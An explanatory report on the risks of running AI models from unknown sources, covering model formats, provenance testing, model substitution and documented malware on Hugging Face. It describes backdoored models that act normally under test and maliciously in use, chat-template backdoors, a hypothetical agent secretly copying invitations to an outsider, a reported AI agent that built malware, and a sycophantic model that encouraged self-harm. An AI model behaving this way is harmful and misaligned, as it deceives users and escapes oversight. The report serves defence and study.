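# Security risks of running an AI model from an unknown source

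## What arrives when you download a model, and what can go wrong?

A large language model is software that takes in text and produces a continuation, such as an answer to a question, a summary or computer code. Most people use one through a website, whose company runs the model on its own machines. Some developers instead publish their models, so anyone with a suitable computer can copy the files and run them without telling anyone. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025), which compiled the download history of 851,000 models on the website Hugging Face, reports that the site has been the main place for sharing models since 2019.

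Anyone who downloads a model from the site is getting something that strangers built. The model is *unvetted* until the person who downloaded it checks where it came from and how it behaves, and many people never do this.

### Weights and training

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it responds. A training program starts with weights that are often random and adjusts them over many examples to bring the output closer to what the developer wants. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes two stages of training. In *pre-training*, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word, such as "years" after "four score and seven". In *fine-tuning*, further training on a much smaller set of examples, such as sample conversations, turns this predictor into a usable assistant.

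The initial training of a leading model costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while later fine-tuning is comparatively cheap. Much of the security problem arises because very few organisations can afford to train a capable model from scratch, but many people can afford to alter one and pass it on.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and customers send the developer their text over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model may still keep the training data and training code secret.

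### The contents of the download

The weights take up nearly all the space in a downloaded model, which also includes several smaller parts. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take up about 16 gigabytes. Uploaders often *quantize* a model, which means rounding the weights so that each needs fewer bits. At four bits per weight, the same model takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop.

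| Part | What it holds | Can it carry code that runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers, in one or more large files | In some file formats, yes |
| Settings | The number and size of the model's layers, and defaults for choosing words | No, but they can point the loading program to code |
| Tokenizer | A fixed list of words and word fragments, each with a number | Normally no |
| Chat template | A small script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads | Yes, in a restricted language |
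| Program code | Python files, for designs that standard software does not support | Yes |
| Model card | The uploader's own description of the model, often with a licence | No |

The file format matters for the first row. Pickle, an older Python format, can run code when a program opens the file. Safetensors holds only numbers and their description. GGUF, the usual choice for personal computers, packs weights, settings, tokenizer and template into a single file. Users normally get the software that runs the model from another source and install it separately.

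Suppose a user types "How far away is the Moon?" into a chat program on a laptop.

1. The program adds the question to the conversation so far, and the chat template writes the whole conversation out as one continuous text, with markers to show where each speaker begins and ends. The template can also insert standing instructions that the user never typed and usually never sees.
2. The tokenizer cuts this text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number from the list.
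3. The running software, which has already arranged the weights in the layers that the settings describe, passes the numbers through them. Each layer does arithmetic with its own weights and hands its result to the next. The last layer yields a score for every token in the list.
4. The software picks one token, usually with some element of chance that favours high scores. The settings fix how much chance. It adds that token to the text and goes back to step 3, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.
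5. The tokenizer turns the chosen numbers back into words, and the answer appears on the screen.

If the download includes Python code, that code starts to run while the software is still building the model, before the user has typed anything. Text passes through the template and the tokenizer on its way between the user and the weights, so somebody who altered either could change the replies while leaving the weights identical to those of a trusted developer. Nothing in steps 2 to 4 opens a file or contacts the internet. The weights produce scores, which are used to produce text, and the surrounding software does everything else.

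### Four kinds of unknown source

The clearest case of an unknown source is an anonymous uploader, a username that the recipient can't connect to any person or institution. Hugging Face (2026) reports in its spring review of the site that independent or unaffiliated developers, many of whom adapt and redistribute other people's models, accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. In September 2026, client software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories, the site's term for project folders, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the site's autumn report. Most models are downloaded so rarely that few people would be in a position to notice if one misbehaved. According to figures from the site's summer report, cited in the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026),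 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories drew 99.2% of all downloads.

People who download a model from a well-known developer can know who made it without knowing what went into it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the "data recipe", the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI asks for. The Initiative argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that without these materials, downstream users may be unable to audit or secure a system fully. Full disclosure is possible but uncommon. Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code together. For most well-known models, recipients rely on the developer's reputation.

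A downloaded model may also be a renamed derivative, which someone made by modifying another model and published under a new name. Derivatives are normal, and most disclose their origin; Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 170,000, 凤凰网 reports. But in a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that companies can adapt and rename a model and build it into products, each "carrying the original model's training and behavior without disclosing its origin". The committees have a political case to make against Chinese models, but a model from any country can be renamed in this way. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, so any participant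 could introduce harmful behaviour, and it is harder to establish who was responsible.

Even users who want a well-known model often download a stranger's copy of it. 华尔街见闻 notes that few of the ten biggest model families have official GGUF versions, and that volunteers have made many unofficial ones. People download GGUF versions of Qwen about 39.6 million times a month. Unsloth, a community account that repackages models, was the third-largest source of derivatives on the site, according to the summer report quoted by Constellation Research. Nothing suggests that these volunteers tamper with the models, but users have to trust them in addition to the original developer.

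With an undisclosed hosted model, no files arrive. The user types into a website or app, and a model on a remote server replies. The operator may name the model, misname it or say nothing, and may replace it at any time. Rescorla regards this as the setting where a malicious provider is most dangerous, because the provider can change the model's behaviour at will and treat particular users differently. The hosted model may well be an open-weight one. For instance, Airbnb's AI assistant uses a customised version of Qwen, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports from the company's evidence to the committees.

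### What running a model locally protects

Running a model locally removes most of the risk that its maker will read, sell or leak what the user types, because the text never reaches the maker. The maker also can't remotely change the weights on the user's disk, so the user can test the same copy as often as needed. Companies get the same benefits by running models on servers they control. The House committees accepted that running Chinese models inside the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

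However, "local" means local to whoever runs the model. Rescorla gives the example of a company that records medical visits and transcribes them with a model on its own machines. The model's developer never sees the recordings, but the transcription company and the firm that supplies the health records system both do, and the patient chose neither of them.

A local copy of a model behaves no better than a hosted one. If training taught the model to mislead, it will still do so on the user's own computer. Companies that host models commonly use filters to catch harmful requests and replies, but a person who runs the weights alone has no filters unless they add them. Flaws in downloaded models are also harder to fix. Casper and colleagues recall that OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the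 updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A developer cannot roll back weights that other people have already downloaded, so the flawed copies stay in use.

### Three routes to harm

The most familiar danger is ordinary malicious code. Some parts of a download can execute, so an attacker can hide a program in one of them, and it will run with the permissions of whoever loads the model. The damage may be complete before the user enters the first prompt, however well the model works. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, advises companies to treat model files like any other third-party software, not as passive data.

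A model can also be harmful because of behaviour it learned in training, which is stored in the values of its weights, even if the files contain no malicious code. An attacker might plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular word, topic or situation activates it, or might train in a goal that the model pursues without disclosing it. Rescorla argues that a customer cannot practically inspect the weights to find out, and that a provider might build a model that performs normally under test and maliciously in real use. Rescorla also concedes that nobody can practically prove ordinary software harmless either. But when a developer publishes source code, an expert can at least read the instructions line by line, which isn't possible with a list of eight billion numbers.

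Finally, the text a model produces can cause harm. A model can give false medical advice or a slanted account of a political event, and a person may act on it. Rescorla suggests that people may accept a direct answer more readily than a page of search results, which sends them to other sources. Software can also act on a model's text, and a program the model writes takes effect once somebody runs it.

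Trained-in behaviour and harmful text overlap, because whatever the weights have learned can leave the machine only as text, which does harm only when a person believes it or a program carries it out. It is still useful to consider them separately, because a recipient can search the model for bad behaviour and, even if the search finds none, limit what the model's text can trigger.

What a model's output can do depends on the tools connected to the model. An *agent* is a model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, edit files or browse the web. Rescorla describes a simple one that books meetings. The user asks for a meeting with Alice and Bob. A program around the model forwards the request, along with descriptions of a tool that looks up free times and a tool that sends invitations. The model replies with specially formatted text that names the first tool. The program recognises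 the format, looks up the calendars and gives the result to the model, without notifying the user. The model then names the second tool, and the program sends the invitations. The user sees a message only after this, saying that the meeting is booked.

If somebody had trained that model to add one outside address to every invitation that mentions a merger, the user would still read the same confirmation. In a plain chat window, the same training could have produced nothing worse than an odd line of text. If the tool runs commands instead of sending invitations, the model can do anything on the computer that the user can do. Harm can also happen without malice. Rescorla mentions a Meta employee working on AI safety whose agent tried to delete all her messages.

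### Who uses downloaded models

Hugging Face now holds more than three million public models, according to 凤凰网. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads of about 1,500 leading open language models by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. About three quarters of those downloads were of models with fewer than ten billion weights, which a good personal computer can run.

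These totals count every request to the server that holds the files, so automated tests that fetch the same model every night raise the figure. A company that copies a model once and then serves millions of customers from its own machines adds a single download. Lambert and Brand find that other measures of use follow the same trends, which makes the growth believable even if the absolute number means little.

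Surveys give more direct evidence about actual users. In May 2026 the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Of those who used open models, 51% ran them in a live product or service, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla adds that 26% named security, privacy or compliance among their difficulties, and 27% named the cost of computing.

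Large companies are among the users of Chinese open-weight models. The House investigation looked at Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. IANS reports that Airbnb's Qwen models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. It also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Airbnb and DoorDash had no contract with the Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so their use of the models did not appear in anyone's sales figures.

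## How can a recipient tell where a model came from?

A model's *provenance* is who made it, what they made it from, and who has changed it since. Evidence of provenance comes from records, which are statements that a maker or distributor attaches to the files, and from tests that compare the model with other models. Tests can work even if the maker wrote nothing down or lied.

Records of a model's origin are often missing. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's field for naming a model's parent is optional, that nobody verifies it, and that over 60% of models on the site document no parentage. Companies also rarely keep records of how they alter a model after downloading it, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

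### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string of characters computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Because a model consists of several files, signing tools hash each one and write a manifest, a list of every file's path and hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. A recipient who hashes their own copy and gets the same list has exactly the same files as the list's author, but still doesn't know who that author was. An attacker who can replace the weights on a download page can probably also replace a hash printed beside them.

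A *digital signature* ties the manifest to its publisher, who has two matching keys, one private and one public. A program uses the private key to compute a signature from the manifest, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the manifest. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) developed a standard format for this through an industry body, the Open Source Security Foundation, and describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. One signature covers every file listed in the manifest, including the settings and tokenizer as well as the weights, so changing only a signed chat template would still make the check fail.

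A successful check proves that the holder of a particular key signed these exact files. The recipient has to find out separately whose key it is. The specification allows keys that no outside authority has verified, so an anonymous uploader can produce a valid signature. Quantizing a model also changes its weight files, so the original developer's signature won't be valid for a volunteer's GGUF copy.

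A valid signature does not show what the developer trained into the model, such as a backdoor, because the signing program computes the signature from the finished files. A developer can sign a model they deliberately sabotaged, or one whose training data somebody else poisoned without their knowledge. Google (2023), which helped to develop model signing, conceded that a signature "cannot answer every question" about a model. Google (2025) listed signed datasets and tamper-proof records about a model as goals for the future. Signing does give the recipient someone to hold responsible, provided that the key belongs to a known person or company.

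A *bill of materials* for AI is a list of what went into a model. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Models don't have passports* that it could record the starting weights, how the developer modified them, the main datasets, any other models that generated training data or graded answers, the licences, and who can still access or update the system after release. This is much closer to what a recipient wants to know, but its accuracy depends on whoever fills it in. Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. A publisher could sign the list, but the signature would prove only that the publisher had made those claims.

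### Misleading names

Most people identify a model by its name, which on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. An attacker can choose a similar name. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, copied its model card almost word for word, and carried malware, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). It was among the site's top trending repositories, with more than 200,000 downloads in a day, though HiddenLayer thinks somebody probably inflated the count.

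Even the correct name can lead to the wrong model. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the abandoned name and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that fetched the model by name would then download the replacement. Usually the programs would fail between the deletion and the takeover, which could alert their users. But if the organisation had first transferred its models to a new account, the site would redirect requests from the old address until an attacker claimed the old name. The programs would then download the attacker's model without any interruption.

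The two researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Both catalogues still offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered some of those account names, uploaded their own models and gained access to the machines that ran them. Google has since introduced daily scans for orphaned models. A recipient who had kept the hash of the original files could detect the swap by checking the new files against it.

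Derivatives published under a new name are harder to trace. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model and releases it under its own brand isn't impersonating anyone, and its signature is valid. Its files have new hashes, which don't match the parent's. If the company doesn't disclose the parent, the recipient has to test for it.

### Comparing outputs

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a derivative still picks many of the same words as its parent. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) use this overlap to test statistically whether a suspect model descends from a candidate parent. The test needs no access to the weights.

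1. Draw a large number of short random prompts whose next token is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues it with "be".
2. Give each prompt to both models and compare the first token that each produces. The similarity, μ, is the share of prompts on which the two tokens match.
3. Do the same with several *control models*, which serve similar purposes but are not ancestors of the suspect. Each control gives its own similarity to the suspect, μᵢ.
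4. For each control, run a z-test, a standard comparison of two proportions. It yields a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large between μ and μᵢ if the candidate were really no closer to the suspect than the control is.
5. Conclude that the suspect descends from the candidate only if the candidate beats every control. Many comparisons mean many chances of a fluke, so the tester applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05.

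Suppose the suspect matches the candidate on 1,200 of 3,000 prompts (40%) and the closest control on 900 (30%). The usual standard error for the difference between these proportions is about 1.2 percentage points, so the ten-point gap is roughly eight standard errors, far too large to be due to chance.

The control models matter because no fixed level of agreement proves that one model descends from another. Two medical models may agree often because both are about medicine. If the controls were all general-purpose models, that agreement would look like evidence of descent.

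Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of its positive verdicts were right, and it found 80–90% of the true derivatives. On the benchmark of smaller, more varied models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of derivatives found from 56% to 77%. But it lowered the share of positive verdicts that were right from 95% to 92%, because the test began to pick up faint similarities unrelated to descent. Poor controls reduced accuracy far more. With only four randomly chosen controls on that benchmark, fewer than 10% of the positive verdicts were right.

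These results come from models with at most four billion weights. Nikolić and colleagues did not study deliberate disguise, and they expect that heavy modification can also hide a parent. The test also picks a single best candidate, which doesn't suit a model with several ancestors, such as one made by *merging* the weights of two or more models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that tests for the most similar candidate, sets it aside and repeats until no candidate stands out. The candidates set aside should include every true relative, with a chosen level of confidence.

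### Comparing weights

Anyone who has downloaded a model can compare its weights directly with another model's, which gives much stronger evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for whether two models began training from separate sets of random weights.

The test relies on the fact that the order of units within a neural network's layers is arbitrary. Each layer contains thousands of units, each with its own weights. If somebody shuffled them and rewired the connections to match, the model would give exactly the same answers. Similar units in two models that started from separate random weights should therefore share positions only by chance. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place. The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other, measures whether the pairs tend to sit in the same positions,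 and combines the results from all the layers into one p-value. For unrelated models, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever data their developers used, so the tester can set the false alarm rate exactly.

Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama-7B and identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. In the comparisons with Llama 2 that they report in detail, the p-values for related models were too small for the computer to represent, while those for unrelated models ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. One of the derivatives had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount Meta used for Llama 2 itself. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

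They found that a simple measure of how far two models' outputs differ couldn't do this. By that measure, a coding model derived from Llama 2 was further from its parent than some unrelated models were. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports the same problem with a fingerprint based on the words a model internally favours as it answers 250 factual prompts. Models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48 for similarity, while models fine-tuned from a shared base scored only 0.39. Correcting for shared vocabulary nearly closed the gap but didn't reverse it. In one trial with five derivatives, the fingerprint ranked the true base first for one and second for the other four, an average rank of 1.8. But when Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts, the weight test did not identify them as related. Matching weights are very hard to explain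 without common ancestry, whereas similar behaviour may come from similar data.

The exact test works only if the two models have the same design and nobody has rearranged the weights to defeat it. Zhu and colleagues also built a more robust version without the mathematical guarantee. It still separated related from unrelated models after whole layers had been retrained from scratch, and it could identify which layers of one Llama model had gone into a smaller one. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, report a score that stays the same when somebody disguises the weights without changing the model's behaviour. It separated descendants from other models perfectly, but the tests were mainly on GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and on even simpler networks. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, ran a broader test on over 110 pairs of open-weight models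 and could distinguish both between families and between close relatives.

The tests are also becoming practical for routine use. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100–300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model instead of downloading all of it, compares the sample with a reference database, and gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. But a weight test can identify a parent model only if the parent's weights are available for comparison, so it can't trace a model to a closed parent.

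Researchers disagree about whether *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one, counts as descent. Zhu and colleagues count the new model as independent because it began from its own random weights. Chang and colleagues use Cisco's definition of provenance, which counts formal distillation as descent. The broader definition seems more useful for security, since Chang and colleagues cite work showing that specially built backdoors can pass from one model to another through distillation. A weight test would miss that connection because it is designed to treat distilled models as independent.

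### Cisco's study of Nemotron and Qwen

Chang and colleagues, from the network company Cisco and the fingerprinting company VAIL, asked whether a model's origin can still be detected after a large company retrains it and releases it under its own brand. They chose Nemotron, a family of models from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA discloses that some Nemotron models began from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from its own, so the researchers knew the models' origins in advance.

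Cisco's method compares weights, while VAIL's derives a fingerprint from a model's responses to fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted how many of the most similar models in a catalogue were Qwen models. They used the nearest 15 of 184 models for Cisco's method and the nearest 100 of 1,159 for VAIL's.

| Origin of the Nemotron model's weights | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco's method | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL's method |
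|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods put the three groups in the order that NVIDIA's documents predict, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance. By Cisco's method, the models with NVIDIA's own weights (middle row) are no closer to Qwen than the average model in the catalogue, but by VAIL's method they are closer. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could make its models behave like Qwen without sharing any weights. Chang and colleagues mention this possibility but say they can't rule out other causes, such as differences between the catalogues.

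The study shows a pattern across groups, which is not enough to identify the parent of one suspicious model. By VAIL's method, the Qwen share for individual Qwen-based models ranged from 0% to 54%, so some showed no sign of their ancestry. Chang and colleagues say that similarity should prompt further inquiry but doesn't prove descent. Even identifying the parent would not establish whether the model is safe. It would tell a recipient which known flaws to look for, but not whether the model inherited them or what the last person to train it added.

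### Checking a hosted model

A user of a hosted service cannot hash the model's files or compare its weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes *model substitution*, in which a provider charges for one model and secretly runs another. The provider usually does this to save money, but the user still ends up talking to an unvetted model. The user can look for evidence only in the replies, and a provider can make detection harder by using the other model for only a random subset of requests.

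*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official ones are unavailable. The researchers identified 17 such services, which 187 academic papers had used, and tested 24 model offerings from three of them. They sent each offering prompts designed to tell models apart and compared its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 didn't match the model advertised. For example, two services that advertised OpenAI's GPT-5 gave answers that most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model. The researchers also checked the method on services they set up themselves, where it wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. Errors at that rate couldn't account for eleven mismatches, though they make any single result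 less certain.

A service could pass the check and still give much less accurate answers. All three services passed the check for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through them, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the right model but cut back its reasoning to save money. A service's price did not predict how far its accuracy fell short.

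Honest providers can also fail text-based audits, because they often add hidden instructions or adjust how the model chooses words, which changes the text. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that added instructions lead to false accusations in these audits, and proposes looking instead at which tools a model chooses when it works as an agent. This method distinguished the two models in all 630 pairs tested.

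*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a way to check whether a service is running the open-weight model it advertises. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model and measures how unlikely that copy would be to produce each of the service's replies. A provider's unusual settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor corrects for an overall shift and then counts the replies that still look out of place. Across 26 services believed to be honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 7%. The method was also tested on services that swapped the model in one reply out of ten. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, it detected the swaps at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. But it failed completely in one case, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with default settings.

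### Restricting by country or judging each model

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that much of American companies' use of Chinese models is hard to track. In their joint report of November 2026, the committees made "Know What Is Running" one of five groups of recommendations.

The committees rely largely on precedent to argue that the country of origin matters. American phone companies kept buying equipment from Huawei and ZTE after Congress warned about it in 2012, because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees argue that renamed models will be harder to find and remove than phone equipment. They also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, makes the more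 commercial argument that Chinese companies give the weights away, sell the services around them and profit from the resulting dependence.

Cisco argues that a country label is a poor substitute for evidence about a particular model, though it takes no position on which restrictions governments should adopt. A rule based on the label can be too broad, because it also covers models that run locally, out of their developers' reach. It can also miss models, because going by the publisher's country would treat every Nemotron model as American, including the 27 in VAIL's catalogue that began as Qwen. Cisco advises regulators to choose evidence that fits the risk. If the concern is spying or a sudden loss of service, they should look at who hosts and updates the system, and if it is inherited flaws, they should look at the weights, training and behaviour. Sanctions and trade policy can use the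 publisher's country directly, because they are concerned with the country itself.

The comparison with Huawei is weak on remote control when models run locally. It is stronger on dependence, because relying on Chinese models could be a problem even if all of them were harmless. The hardest disagreement is over hidden behaviour. If tests could reliably find backdoors, a model's origin would matter little. Until they can, it is reasonable to ask who trained a model and who could pressure them. A model's origin can be a reason for suspicion, but it is not evidence about any particular model.

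A restriction based on a model's origin would also need the lineage tests described above, or companies could avoid it by renaming the model. Regulators would have to decide how much similarity is enough to ban a product, although the tests' developers warn against treating a match as proof. They would also have to decide whether a model that an American company trained from scratch on Qwen's answers counts as Chinese.

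## Can the model file attack the computer that loads it?

Attackers have repeatedly uploaded models meant to take over the computers that load them. In most of the cases researchers documented in 2026, the attack worked only if someone ran a script, allowed the model's own code to run, or copied a command. A download can do harm in four ways regardless of what the model was trained to do, and the safetensors format prevents some of them.

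| Route | What sets it off | What safetensors prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | A program opens the file | Code in the weights file | Pickle files elsewhere in the same download |
| Program code | The user allows the model's own code to run | Nothing | The whole route |
| Flaw in loading software | A program with the flaw loads the model | Flaws that depend on opening a pickle | Flaws in how the software handles settings, templates and code |
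| Chat template | The user sends a message | Nothing | The whole route, because the template sits in a separate file |

### Files that run code when opened

Pickle is a general tool for saving data from a Python program. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loading program carries out to rebuild the saved data. An instruction can call almost any function on the computer. This makes the format convenient but also lets an attacker add an instruction that starts a program. PyTorch, a common toolkit for building models, has traditionally saved them as compressed pickle files.

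The Hacker News reported in March 2024 that the software security company JFrog had found as many as 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. Many of them apparently came from a South Korean research network, according to the news summary *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, so security researchers may have made them as experiments. In a wider search, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (*Models Are Codes*, 2024) monitored a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group for over three months and found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. Some of these gave an attacker remote control of the machine, and others stole passwords from the browser.

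Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files, but in early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious ones that the scanner had not flagged, partly because the files were damaged. The scanner was designed for valid files, so it reported an error and missed the malicious instructions. Loading software doesn't check the whole file first, so it would have carried out those instructions before it reached the damage. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than a working attack. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and improved the scanner.

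Attackers still use pickle. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a file from March 2026 that was disguised as a Qwen2 model and would have let an attacker remotely control the computer that loaded it. The file stayed online for three days and was downloaded 108 times, and none of the site's scanners flagged it. Its size alone showed it couldn't be a language model, because a file of about ten kilobytes can hold only about 5,000 weights at two bytes each.

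Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to remove this risk. A safetensors file contains no instructions to carry out. The loading software also rejects a file unless its listed blocks of numbers fill it exactly, which leaves no space for an extra program. Because most major developers now use safetensors, a pickle file can be a warning sign. In *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner*, JFrog's Or Peles describes a fake DeepSeek model that delivered a cryptocurrency-mining program. The fake model was in PyTorch format, while the official DeepSeek models use safetensors.

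### Code that the user agrees to run

When a model comes with its own Python code, Hugging Face's main loading library runs that code only if the user turns on the "trust remote code" setting. Once the setting is on, storing the weights as safetensors gives no protection against that code.

The model card of the repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter in May 2026 had instructions to download the files and run a script, so the attack didn't even need this setting. On Windows, according to HiddenLayer, the script fetched a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts, and took screenshots. All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two predictable patterns, which suggests that the attacker used fake accounts to make it look popular. HiddenLayer also found nearly the same script in six repositories that another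 account had uploaded two weeks earlier under names borrowed from Qwen, DeepSeek and other popular model families.

A campaign in the autumn of 2026 did rely on the setting. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news account, summarises an investigation by the company Pluto Security, which found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics chips. Instead of a model, the most popular one contained a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as part of the operating system and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access, and a later one could break out of the isolated environment in which servers often run such software.

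The repositories drew more than 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them for the fake that contained no model. Pluto Security warns that this is not the number of infected servers. The researchers saw nine computers, probably in one cluster, begin mining at the same moment, which is better evidence that the attack reached real machines. The computers stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, another 19 repositories appeared within days.

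In November 2026 JFrog reported that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested malicious models under the direction of someone JFrog could not identify (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). On 24 November the agent published a fake Llama model designed to collect passwords and access keys from servers and post them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds later the agent loaded the model as a test. The code worked and published the agent's own access key and database password. The leaked data also showed that the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

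The fake Llama model used three routes at once, and each met a different defence:

- Its Python code ran only if the user had turned on the "trust remote code" setting.
- Its two pickle files could not run their code in PyTorch 2.6 or later, where the default setting blocks it.
- Its chat template tried to break out of the restricted language in which templates run. Hugging Face's library prevents this, but some server software does not.

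Someone with current software and default settings would therefore have been safe. Five hours later the same account published a model that contained only code, with no weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face gave no warning. That day the site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories, nine of which were malformed test uploads. JFrog found no sign that the code had stolen anything from a real victim.

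### Flaws in the loading software

A user who refuses to run any of the model's code still depends on the loading software to respect that choice. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports three flaws in a Hugging Face library that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite the safeguard against custom code. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, June 2026) reports another flaw that let malicious models run code.

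The software that handles chat templates can have flaws too. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in llama-cpp-python, a program for running GGUF models, that its developers fixed in May 2024. The program processed templates without a sandbox, so a malicious template could run any code on the computer. Users get such fixes by updating their software, but updates don't fix flaws that nobody has reported yet.

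Distributors also run loading software. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how HiddenLayer showed in 2024 that a malicious PyTorch model could be used to impersonate the bot that converts models on Hugging Face to safetensors. An attacker could then have proposed changes to other people's models under the bot's trusted name. In July 2026, attackers got into Hugging Face's internal systems through a malicious dataset that the company's software processed. The company found no evidence that they had changed any public models, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

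### Instructions hidden in the chat template

A chat template can do harm without running any code outside its restricted language, because it can add instructions to the prompt that the user never sees. An attacker can write the template to add them only when the user's message contains a trigger phrase, which creates a backdoor without changing the model's weights.

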